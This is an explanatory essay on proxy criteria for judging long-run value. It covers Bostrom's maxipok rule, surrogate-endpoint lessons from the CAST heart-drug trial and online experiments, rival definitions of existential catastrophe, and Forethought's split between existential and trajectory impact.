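# Proxy Criteria for Long-Run Value: Maxipok, Option Value and Existential Security

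## Why judge long-run plans by a proxy, and what makes a proxy good?

A proxy criterion is a target people pursue because it is nearer and easier to judge than what they ultimately care about. Cancer researchers who want patients to live longer often measure tumour size, because survival takes years to observe. Philosophers have proposed proxy criteria for long-run value, the total value of everything that happens from now on. Humanity may have a very long future, so most of that value may lie in centuries that nobody alive today will see. Anyone who wants to do the most good has a reason to ask how an act will affect those centuries, but cannot calculate the answer.

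Most of the discussion has focused on three criteria. The first is to make it as likely as possible that humanity avoids permanent disaster. The second is to keep options open, so that later, better-informed people can correct mistakes. The third is to reach a state where the risk of permanent disaster is low and stays low. More recent proposals combine these criteria.

*Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), the transcript of a phone call between Holden Karnofsky, Carl Shulman, Robert Wiblin, Paul Christiano and Nick Beckstead, illustrates the difficulty of judging plans directly by their long-run effects. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, a charity recommender that had worked hard to estimate how much bed nets reduce infant deaths. One participant suggested that GiveWell would learn more by asking how lower infant mortality affects a country after 50, 100 or 1,000 years. Karnofsky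 agreed that such questions were very important, but doubted that he would ever drop a promising cause because a back-of-the-envelope calculation about events thousands of years away favoured another.

### What the calculation would have to include

Expected value is the average of the possible values of an outcome, each weighted by its probability. In his 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used voting as an example. One ballot may have a chance of one in several million of deciding an election, but if the winner's policies affect millions of lives, the expected benefit can still justify a trip to the polling station. The same reasoning applies to the far future, where a tiny change in the probability of an enormous outcome can have more expected value than a certain benefit today.

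Existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe, which is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Lock-in is entry into a state of values, institutions or power that society is extremely unlikely ever to leave. A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is, given that no existential catastrophe occurs. Suppose a world government adopts a constitution that nobody will ever be able to amend. If it sets up a tyranny that wastes nearly all the value the future could have held, the lock-in is an existential catastrophe. If the constitution is decent but has one serious moral blind spot, the future is permanently worse than it could have been, even though no existential catastrophe has occurred.

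Researchers disagree about how much room there is for these milder losses and gains. *Beyond Existential Risk* (Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi, Forethought, 2026) argues that many interventions can substantially change the long-term future in ways other than by changing existential risk. Their summary, Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, says that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century, and that people now could influence them.

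It can be hard to tell even whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad. Bostrom imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. By ordinary standards this is a small, clear improvement. But the department's work may bring advanced AI slightly closer, and that may be the mailing list's largest effect. If a faster arrival leaves less time to prepare, the secretary has made the world worse in expectation. Bostrom calls an idea that overturns a plan in this way a "crucial consideration". In one of his examples, about whether to fund a hazardous technology such as nanotechnology, he went through seven steps, each reversing the one before, and saw no reason to think the seventh was the last. Philosophers call the extreme case cluelessness, which means having no adequate grounds to say whether an act's total consequences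 are better or worse than those of an alternative.

### The chess program's evaluation function

Chess programs face a smaller version of this problem. Ideally a program would follow every line of play to the end of the game and pick the first move that leads to a win, but the number of lines grows exponentially. So it searches perhaps a dozen moves and countermoves ahead, stops, and scores the position it has reached with a formula that is cheap to compute. Bostrom's slides give the formula as a weighted sum:

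Eval(chess) = c₁ × material + c₂ × mobility + c₃ × king safety + c₄ × centre control + …

In chess, material is a weighted count of the pieces, with a pawn worth one point and a queen about eleven in Bostrom's rough figures. Mobility falls when the pieces are crammed into a corner. These features are useful proxies for winning because positions that score high on them have tended to turn into wins, though a player can be a queen ahead and still lose on the next move. Bostrom suggested that welfare economists do something similar when they rate policies by a weighted mix of GDP, employment, equality and the state of the environment.

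His counterpart for civilisation has two layers. The first is maxipok, his rule of maximising the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, which he described as "at best, a rule of thumb". Because that probability is hard to estimate for a concrete plan, he added a second layer, in which the score for maxipok depends on wisdom, coordination and differential technological development. This last term means slower progress on dangerous technologies and faster progress on those that reduce existential risk. He thought the best future needs very large amounts of technology, insight and coordination together. The order in which they arrive also matters, because a society would want enough peace and understanding before it acquired the means to destroy itself.

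Under this scheme, a good peace treaty scores well because it improves coordination, better coordination lowers existential risk, and lower existential risk raises long-run value. Each of those links needs its own defence. Bostrom called the scheme a first sketch and gave no weights, so we cannot yet use it to choose between small gains in wisdom and small gains in coordination.

He was more definite about what a useful "signpost" requires. People should be able to see it from afar, so that they can tell whether a particular act moves them towards it, and they should have strong reason to be sure that more of it is better. "Maximise expected value" fails the first requirement, because adopting it brings no one closer to a decision. "Maximise the number of people in this room" meets the first but fails the second, because nobody knows whether a fuller room is good for the far future. He tentatively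 accepted international peace and cooperation as signposts, rejected faster computer hardware, and was unsure about economic growth.

### Shulman's candidates and his warning

Carl Shulman, who took part in the 2013 call, had been looking for similar measures, but he started with statistics that governments and researchers already collect. *What proxies to use for flow-through effects?* (Shulman 2013) lists total GDP, population, income per head, schooling and test scores, life expectancy, international peace, the quality of institutions, the environment, technological progress and scientific output. "Flow-through effects" are the indirect, later consequences of an intervention, such as how a country changes when fewer of its children die.

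Most entries come with reservations. A larger GDP means that protection with a fixed price, such as asteroid defence, takes a smaller share of income, but it also makes harms with a fixed price more likely. Longer lives benefit the people who live them, but their effect on the far future is less clear. Older populations appear less violent, but they also hold views typical of earlier decades, which is a drawback if morality is improving. Technology adds to wealth and capacity but also brings dangerous transitions sooner, and Shulman called the net effect ambiguous. For science, he found plenty of counts of papers, patents and researchers, but no measure of the work's quality comparable to a pupil's test score.

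Many of these measures are correlated across countries. Income per head correlates so closely with life expectancy and education that the Human Development Index, which combines all three, looks very much like income alone. Shulman warned that raising one measure may not raise the others, because the causal relations between them are unclear and an outside push on one may break its correlation with the rest. A commenter on his post gave GDP as an example. GDP changes when people start paying for favours they used to swap, it can count the sale of assets as income, and countries exploit such flaws to improve their numbers. The general pattern is called Goodhart's law.

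### Four tests

Bostrom's two requirements for a signpost, his separate question about leverage (how much good a given effort can do) and Shulman's warning together yield four tests for any proxy criterion:

1. Tracking: acts that do better by the proxy also do better, in expectation, by long-run value.
2. Estimation: people can judge, before they act, how an act will affect the proxy.
3. Influence: people can actually move the proxy, and by enough to matter.
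4. Robustness: the proxy goes on tracking long-run value once people aim at it.

A proxy can pass one test but fail another. Long-run value, used as its own proxy, tracks the goal perfectly but can't be estimated. GDP is easy to estimate and governments can influence it, but Bostrom could not tell whether growth is good for the far future.

Tracking has an exact statistical form. Write V for long-run value, a for the chosen act and S for the level that the proxy reaches. The proxy is a complete stand-in for value when

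E[V | a, S] = E[V | S].

The left side is the expected value of the future given both the act and the resulting level of the proxy, S. The right side is the expected value given S alone. If the two are equal, then once we know S, learning which act was chosen doesn't change the expected value. Suppose the proxy is the number of nuclear weapons in the world, which is on Shulman's list. One treaty might halve that number through inspections that build trust between rivals, while another might halve it because the rivals have moved their money into engineered pathogens. S is the same under both treaties, but humanity's prospects differ, so the condition fails.

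The condition comes from the statistician Ross Prentice's 1989 work on clinical trials. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives his stricter version, which requires that, given the short-term measure, the whole distribution of the final outcome, not just its average, be statistically independent of the treatment. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) identifies two ways this can fail. Part of the treatment's effect may bypass the short-term measure, as the pathogens bypass the warhead count. Or a hidden factor may affect both the short-term measure and the final outcome, so that they move together without the first causing the second. In bad cases the treatment improves the proxy but worsens the outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

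No proxy for the far future is likely to satisfy the equation exactly, but a proxy is good enough for a decision-maker if it ranks the available acts correctly.

### The heart drugs that worked on the proxy

In medicine, a sensible proxy once ranked the options in the wrong order. People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and those who do have a higher risk of sudden death. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives.

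The investigators first gave patients one of three drugs and checked the effect with a portable heart monitor. The extra beats subsided in 1,727 patients, three quarters of those recruited. Only these patients entered the main comparison, in which the investigators randomly assigned each to the active drug or a placebo. A drug had therefore already improved the proxy in everyone in the comparison. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) gives 56 deaths among the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide (7.7 per cent) over an average of ten months, against 22 among the 725 on placebo (3.0 per cent). The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

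The trial did not overturn the correlation between extra beats and sudden death. The mistake was to infer from it that reducing a patient's extra beats would make the patient live longer. A patient could have few extra beats because their heart was healthy or because a drug had suppressed them, and the outlook was different in each case. To predict survival, a doctor therefore had to know how the patient had been treated as well as what the proxy showed.

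The lesson is itself limited, because evidence that a proxy works or fails applies only to the kind of case that produced it. A recent review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argues that doctors applied the result to many heart conditions that the trial had not examined.

### Learning a proxy from cases that have finished

CAST could expose the bad proxy because its investigators counted deaths. Economists often have to decide before the final outcome is known, and they have developed methods for estimating it from other data. Athey and colleagues use two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and shows how a programme changed people's short-term results. The second covers different people and records both their short-term results and their long-term outcomes, but not which of them took part in the programme. The researchers use the second dataset to combine many short-term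 results into a single forecast of the long-term outcome, called the surrogate index. They then use the experiment to estimate how much the programme changed that index.

Researchers tested whether short-term results could predict long-term effects, using a Californian job-training scheme of the 1980s with nine years of records. They hid the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. Six quarters of results were enough to estimate the effect after nine years closely.

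The forecast depends on the surrogate condition and on short-term and final results being linked in the same way in both datasets. Athey and colleagues point out that the surrogate condition has no testable implications when the data are split this way. Their remedy is a "library" of past studies in which researchers record which short-term measures correctly predicted which long-term outcomes.

Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, take up the case where no single measure is any good. In their model a treatment changes some hidden state, such as a customer's satisfaction, and the hidden state determines the long-term outcome. Clicks, visits and purchases are noisy readings of it. A forecast from noisy readings understates the true effect, and adding readings reduces the error. In the simplest version, with k equally noisy proxies, the forecast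 recovers this share of the effect:

k × s² / (k × s² + e²)

Here s² is the variance of the hidden state and e² is the variance of the noise in each proxy. If the two are equal, one proxy recovers half of the true effect and nine recover 90 per cent. On the Californian data, extending the average effect of the first 32 quarters gave a figure outside the confidence interval for the true effect in the last year. The preferred method, ridge regression, shrinks the weights on the proxies to avoid fitting noise. Adding more quarters and more kinds of measurement brought its estimates closer to the true effect.

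This offers some support for judging civilisation by several measures at once, as Bostrom and Shulman both proposed. But new proxies help most when they capture a part of the hidden state that the existing ones measure badly, so a tenth index of institutional quality would add little. The model also assumes that the treatment works only through the hidden state. Adding proxies averages out noise, but it doesn't help if that assumption is false. More measurements of heart rhythm, for example, would not have corrected a forecast for the CAST drugs.

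Online platforms have the richest supply of past cases, and the larger ones run at least 10,000 experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. It reports that short-run and long-run effects usually point the same way. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. Effects sometimes reverse, often when a change affects the quality of content. When Facebook removed some quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, those users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years.

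The specialists also described a failure of robustness. A company notices that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. It starts sending a notification every seven days, and activity on day 7 rises but no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before. The original data included no such notifications, so the company could not have learned their effect from it. The fourth test connects with the surrogate condition here, because E[V | a, S] = E[V | S] has to hold for new acts devised to raise S as well as for the acts behind the historical record. Sigerson and colleagues report general agreement that a proxy works only among experiments of the same class, and they conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

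"Long-term" in that setting typically means about six months. There is no second dataset for the far future. To decide how much a cramped position hurts a player's chances, chess programmers could draw on machine learning and on masters who had seen how thousands of games ended. Nobody has a similar record of civilisations that shows how wise and coordinated they were and how valuable their next million years turned out to be. Studies of decades or centuries can test some of the nearer links, such as whether a kind of treaty makes war less frequent. Beyond that, the case for a proxy has to rest on an argument about how a present act could still matter after a million years, and whether the proxy covers those possibilities. Bostrom's case for maxipok is an argument of this kind.

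## What does maxipok tell us to do, and why?

The case for maxipok starts from how much a long future could contain. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, used this to compare faster technological progress with safer progress. A decade later Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, developed it into a rule for anyone who wants to benefit humankind as a whole. Together the two papers contain an argument with five premises:

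1. Human lives usually have positive value, these values add up, and a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet.
2. The future could contain an astronomical number of such lives.
3. An existential catastrophe would destroy all or nearly all of that value.
4. People alive now can change the probability of such a catastrophe, if only slightly.
5. Anyone acting for the good of humankind as a whole should prefer the act with the higher expected value.

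If all five are true, a very small cut in existential risk has more expected value than almost any ordinary good deed.

### What the argument assumes about value

The premise about lives contains most of the argument's moral assumptions. If values add up, a future with ten times as many people, all equally well off, is ten times as good. A happy life in a million years counts as much as one today if timing makes no difference. Bostrom presented this as a simplified version of one important class of moral theories, without trying to show that those theories are correct.

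The assumptions can be weaker than this. In 2003 Bostrom allowed that a good life might involve relationships, character or beauty as well as pleasure. Some of what matters might not add up at all. A civilisation's diversity, for example, may grow ever more slowly as its population rises. He thought the conclusion would hold as long as some significant part of value does add up, and that it could hold even with some discounting for time.

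Other moral outlooks also give reasons to avoid existential catastrophe, but do not give this goal the same priority. The philosopher Robert Adams describes the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. We may also have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. Bostrom cited both ideas, but accepted that moral theories may differ substantially on how much priority to give to avoiding existential catastrophe. The philosopher James Lenman, whom he also cited, argues that it matters little when humankind dies out, provided it does not happen too soon.

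### What a tiny cut in risk is worth

Bostrom's lowest estimate leaves out space travel. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If a life lasts about a century, the total is

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

The larger estimate assumes that most future minds will run on computers powered by stars. It also assumes that a star supplies enough energy for 10⁴² operations a second, that a human brain needs 10¹⁷, and that an average star lasts five billion years. Across the accessible universe, this gives 10⁵⁴ years of human-like experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. An estimate of 10³⁴ years of life, for biological humans living around other stars, falls between the smaller and larger estimates.

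Now suppose a project lowers existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point. That is a change in probability of 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸. On the Earth-only estimate, its expected value is

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives.

The project is worth a hundred million lives in expectation, a hundred times as much as saving a million people for certain.

For the larger estimate, Bostrom assumed only a 1 per cent chance that 10⁵² lives are possible, and a cut in risk of a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. These figures multiply to 10³⁰ lives. He gave the result as a hundred billion times a billion, or 10²⁰, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. The error does not change his conclusion, but an argument that holds despite an error of that size will also rank almost any reduction in existential risk, however small or speculative, above any benefit that does not affect that risk. In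 a note, he acknowledged that extremely small chances and infinite values raise unresolved problems for theories of this kind, and set them aside.

The calculation also counts the entire future that could follow as a benefit of the project. The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged this step because a later catastrophe could still cut that future short.

Ordinary good deeds affect existential risk too. Bostrom thought that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its effect on total existential risk than for the lives themselves. He thought this effect could be good or bad, as with the secretary's mailing list.

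### Why safety outranks speed

At first sight, the astronomical number of potential future lives seems to favour haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom calculated that if a mature civilisation could use the energy of these stars to run human-like minds, each century of delay in settling the supercluster would lose about 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. Even if only biological humans count, the loss is more than ten trillion potential lives a second. Bostrom called this loss from delay "astronomical waste", although, according to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now often use the phrase for the loss if settlement fails or goes badly.

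But settlement may never happen, and the cost of that is far greater. Suppose a settled region would produce value at a steady rate for T years, counted from today, and humanity has a probability P of settling it. The expected value is proportional to P × T. A safety measure raises the probability by r but delays settlement by d years, so the expected value becomes proportional to (P + r) × (T − d). The two are equal when

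d = r × T ÷ (P + r).

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years and r is one percentage point, d is at least ten million years, because P + r cannot exceed 1. This matches Bostrom's figure of over ten million years. People could realistically cause delays of years or decades. A measure that caused a 50-year delay would lose one twenty-millionth of the available time, while raising the chance of having any of it by one percentage point. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

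The ranking changes if future people do not count in this way. On a person-affecting view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do, so a lost chance to create happy people is no loss to anyone. Extinction would then matter because it would cut perhaps 40 years from the life of each of the six billion people alive in 2003. Bostrom judged that loss similar in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but no longer dominant. If some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from space settlement, they would have much more to lose from a catastrophe. They would also have a strong interest in reaching that stage quickly, since they could die of old age before it arrives.

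Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked through a modern version of this trade-off, counting only people who already exist. In the simplest model they have an average of 40 years left. If they build superintelligence and it goes well, medicine keeps their death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds and they can expect about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of that disaster, building it now gives a longer expected life than never building it when

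(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be one third. When waiting makes the launch safer, the model often recommends some delay, but typically a single-digit number of years unless the starting risk is very high and safety work is slow. Bostrom left the impersonal standpoint, which includes possible future generations, for later work, so this does not retract the 2003 result. It does show how much that result owes to the premise that people who do not yet exist count equally.

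### The rule and its limits

Bostrom's 2013 wording is "Maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", hence the name. An OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe.

Bostrom intended maxipok for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, so it does not tell a parent how to treat a child. He called it "not a principle of absolute validity", because preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral end. He meant it as a guide for setting priorities, so that scarce altruistic effort goes where it does the most good. He also denied that existential catastrophes are bad by definition, since one could prevent another that would have been worse.

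Maxipok is a rule of thumb, which can be useful despite exceptions, so a single counterexample does not refute it. Forethought argues against a stronger claim, that people who want to do the most good impartially should make reducing existential risk their only priority. More precisely, the claim is that when the long-term stakes are highest, any act that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk.

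Maxipok sounds cautious, so readers may confuse it with maximin, the rule of choosing the act with the best worst case, but the two rules can give opposite advice. Suppose a government can pay for either a festival or a programme to detect new pathogens, and the programme would cut the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If extinction is the only possible existential catastrophe, the programme raises the probability of an OK outcome from 90 to 99 per cent, and maxipok recommends it.

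Maximin ignores those probabilities and compares choices only by their worst possible outcomes. Some risk of extinction remains whatever the government does. Bostrom's example is a vacuum phase transition, a change in the state of space that could begin in a distant galaxy and destroy the Earth without warning. If that happens tomorrow, the pathogen programme will have achieved nothing, but people will at least have enjoyed the festival, so maximin recommends the festival. Bostrom wrote that the rule implies we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow, which he found tempting but implausible. His objection does not necessarily apply to John Rawls's maximin, a principle of justice that favours the worst-off members of society.

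### Four kinds of existential catastrophe

People need to know which outcomes to avoid before they can apply maxipok. Bostrom's classification of these outcomes depends on technological maturity, the point where a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible.

| Class | What happens | Does classifying it require a value judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | No |
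| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | No |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed | Yes |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, but later developments permanently ruin them | Yes |

"Humanity" here means Earth-originating intelligent life, so it would not count as extinction if our descendants evolved or redesigned themselves into another species. If they died out when the universe could no longer support life, having already achieved most of what they could, Bostrom would call that an existential success rather than a catastrophe.

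Civilisation might stagnate by collapsing and never recovering, by repeatedly collapsing and recovering, or by levelling off far below maturity, perhaps because a stable world regime blocks new technology. An observer with enough information could recognise any of these outcomes, or extinction, without holding a view about what makes a future good. Oddly, this means that premature extinction counts as an existential catastrophe even on a moral theory that implies there is little wrong with it.

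Flawed realisation, by contrast, depends on a judgement about what is valuable. The flaw must be irremediable, meaning that nobody can feasibly put it right, and dismal, meaning that the future achieves only a small part of the value it could otherwise have had. One of Bostrom's examples is a world where machines have replaced biological minds but are not conscious, though the world might be rich and technologically advanced. Someone who thinks that value requires experience will call this a catastrophe, but someone who values knowledge or complexity for its own sake may not, even if they agree on every fact about the machines. Subsequent ruination also requires a value judgement, because it applies only to civilisations whose prospects were good to begin with.

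People can misjudge the probability of an OK outcome because they are wrong about ethics. Bostrom imagined a perfectly reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked ideal but was badly flawed. He took this uncertainty about what is valuable as a reason to preserve and improve humanity's ability to recognise it.

### Rival definitions, different verdicts

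Even people who agree about values can disagree about whether an event is an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) compared definitions based on extinction, lost value, lost expected value and lost potential. A definition based only on extinction is too narrow because it leaves out permanent tyranny and collapse without recovery. Most writers, including Bostrom, refer to the destruction of humanity's potential, but "potential" can mean several things.

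Humanity's potential might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves tests this reading with a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and is very likely to last until humanity dies out, with about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 and the expected value of the future before the takeover was 50. If the regime produces nothing of value and a successful revolt would restore the earlier prospects, the expected value falls to 0.5. The best possible future is still worth 100, because a revolt might succeed. The takeover is therefore an existential catastrophe if we define that as a large loss of expected value, since 99 per cent is lost, but not if we define it as a large loss of potential.

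Greaves thinks a tyrannical takeover should count as an existential catastrophe. She adds that if "possible" includes anything physics does not strictly forbid, even extinction might leave humanity's potential intact, since a freak quantum fluctuation could bring everyone back. Another reading defines potential as the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. That also fails to count the takeover as a catastrophe, because tyranny is dangerous precisely when people are not expected to act well. She concludes that "potential", properly understood, is the same as expected value.

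Her definition can be written as a test. Let V be the value of the future, C the event in question and X the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X]).

The left side is the expected value lost through C. The bracket on the right is the loss from extinction, and α is the fraction of that loss that counts as "large". Greaves says that 50 per cent and 90 per cent would both be reasonable choices for α. An event that destroyed 70 per cent of the expected value would be a catastrophe if α were 50 per cent, but not if it were 90 per cent.

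The "if" can also be read as evidential or causal. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, and its subjects later find out. Their discovery is evidence that the future will be much worse, but it does not cause the loss. Greaves therefore prefers the causal reading, under which only the takeover is a catastrophe.

Greaves also favours requiring the loss to be permanent. In another of her cases, a powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people this century, more than the expected number of people after 2200, and all of them live in torment. They leave no descendants, and life then returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as the loss from extinction, but humanity's later prospects are unaffected. Greaves considers the case unrealistic and would exclude it from the definition. Taken literally, maxipok would then class this history as OK.

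The regime that might fall creates the opposite difficulty. If the revolt succeeds, Greaves suggests describing the whole episode as an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that is as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. But an OK outcome is one that avoids existential catastrophe, so on this description no outcome after the takeover is OK, and maxipok gives the rebels no reason to try. A definition based on the value actually lost avoids this problem because it doesn't count a takeover that ends in recovery as an existential catastrophe. This definition suits maxipok better because maxipok applies to whole outcomes, although nobody could apply the definition with certainty at the time.

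### How good does "OK" have to be?

The threshold matters most for futures that are wonderful by ordinary standards but use almost none of the available resources. Stein-Perlman (2021), in *The Governance Problem and the "Pretty Good" X-Risk*, describes an "Earthly Utopia" that lasts ten billion years. Almost everyone in it has a better life than anyone has lived so far, with freedom, beauty, discovery and deep relationships. The only condition is that humanity can never use resources from outside the solar system.

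Stein-Perlman expected that almost any group of people today would gladly accept this bargain, but that wiser versions of them would probably see it as the greatest catastrophe ever. The post is now labeled "No longer endorsed". A reader also doubted that such a future was likely or stable, since most visions of humanity's future include expansion into space. The example is still useful for testing a definition, which has to classify unlikely cases too.

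Suppose ten billion people live in the Earthly Utopia at any time. Over ten billion years, that makes 10²⁰ years of life, or 10¹⁸ lives of a century each. This is a hundred times Bostrom's estimate for the Earth, but only one part in 10³⁴ of his larger estimate. If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives and the larger estimate is right, the Earthly Utopia achieves only a minute part of the value it could have had, and the loss is permanent. It therefore meets his definition of a flawed realisation. Measuring the loss by expected value makes little difference. Even if humanity had only a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching 10⁵² lives, it would be giving up 10⁴³ lives in expectation.

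Common sense, however, suggests that the Earthly Utopia is OK. Forethought describes a similar world, with a hundred billion wonderfully happy people at a time, and observes that it seems to have at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. Intuitively, no future is so good that we should give up a guarantee of this world for a 0.1 per cent chance of that future and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction.

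The choice of threshold for an OK outcome can reverse what maxipok recommends. For example, a cautious policy might have a 90 per cent chance of the Earthly Utopia and a 10 per cent chance of extinction, while a bold policy has a 20 per cent chance of a flourishing civilisation across the galaxies and an 80 per cent chance of extinction. If the Earthly Utopia counts as OK, maxipok favours the cautious policy. If it counts as an existential catastrophe, maxipok treats its ten billion years of happiness as no better than extinction and favours the bold policy, because the cautious one has no chance of an OK outcome.

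Many decisions do not depend on this dispute. Both sides can support a defence against asteroids, because neither counts extinction as an OK outcome. They would disagree about a treaty that secured peace by confining humanity to the solar system for ever. Dichotomy is the claim that, whatever we do, almost all possible futures are either near-worthless or near-best. If it is true, few cases are close to the threshold, but people would still have to decide which group the Earthly Utopia belongs to.

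## Does avoiding catastrophe capture most of what matters about the future?

People can improve the long-term future by making existential catastrophe less likely, or by making the future better if no catastrophe happens. Maxipok considers only the first. In 2013, Nick Beckstead objected that a vast future population does not by itself make existential risk the right target. Greaves and Tarsney quote his alternative in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, which is that what matters most, in expectation, is to do what is best for "the general trajectory along which our descendants develop". On Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, cutting existential risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth a hundred million lives. Making each of those future lives better by one part in a hundred million would be worth about the same.

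### Two kinds of impact

In their paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects with a formula. They compare an act x with a baseline b, in which people waste the time or money that x would have used. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. Suppose a catastrophe leaves a future worth about zero. The act then has an expected value of PxKx, and the baseline has PbKb. Adding and subtracting PxKb splits the difference between them:

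PxKx − PbKb = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The term (Px − Pb)Kb is the act's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The term Px(Kx − Kb) is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs.

An act can score well on one term and badly on the other. MacAskill and Assadi imagine that advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth, with a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk. It would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If the future without this government is worth 1, the expected values are

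without the government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

with the government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95.

The existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so maxipok recommends the government even though it makes the future worse by 0.04 in expectation.

If the government lowers the value of the future by a fraction L, the two options are equal when 1 − L = 0.99, a loss of 1 per cent. In general, the break-even loss is (Px − Pb) ÷ Px, so removing a 20 per cent risk from the terrorists would justify any loss below 20 per cent. If the 1 per cent risk instead returned every century, the chance of surviving six centuries without the government would be 0.99⁶, or about 94 per cent, and the government would become the better choice. The example shows that maxipok can give the wrong answer, but not how often it does.

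The formula also depends on catastrophe being worth about zero. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) assigns a value of 100 per cent to a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and counts a future as near zero if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A future full of suffering could be worth far less than zero, and the formula would then need another term.

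Human extinction might not leave the universe empty. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill gives a better-than-even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos. If both chances were exactly 50 per cent, there would be a 25 per cent chance that our region stayed empty. Preventing human extinction would then be worth 75 per cent less than the simple calculation implies, assuming the replacements were as good as us.

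### Are nearly all futures either very good or worthless?

Maxipok would rarely mislead if people had little chance of making a future in which humanity survives better or worse. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad, and less useful when many plausible scenarios vary continuously in value.

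Dichotomy is the strong version of this picture. According to Forethought, it implies maxipok if people can change the total probability of the near-worthless futures and if differences within each group of futures are small compared with the gap between the two groups. Any act that achieves 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall impact must then achieve nearly as much of the greatest possible existential impact, say 88 per cent.

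Dichotomy looks doubtful at first, because a dictator with permanent control of the world could devote it to the best ends, the worst, or anything in between. Defenders of Dichotomy need a reason to expect that almost no futures fall in the middle of that range.

### Convergence on the best

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures an object that comes close enough. On this view, a society good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value will probably go on to achieve 90 per cent.

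If future people are immensely rich, even those with weak moral motives could spend most of their resources on moral ends. Suppose someone's utility is U = f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral ends. Each extra unit of x adds less utility than the one before, while each unit of y adds the same amount. For example, let f(x) = ln x and g(y) = y/1,000. Another unit of personal spending adds about 1/x, so once x reaches 1,000, moral spending adds more. A person with 1,000 units therefore spends everything on themselves, while a person with a million spends 99.9 per cent on moral ends, although both care equally about morality.

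But the argument works for any desire that wealth doesn't satisfy, and many such desires have nothing to do with morality. Someone might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as a hobby. A person who wants to be the richest in the world could stop after succeeding, but if many people want this, the competition never ends. Moral motives can also be mistaken, as in Forethought's example of people who use their wealth to build endless temples to their favoured god.

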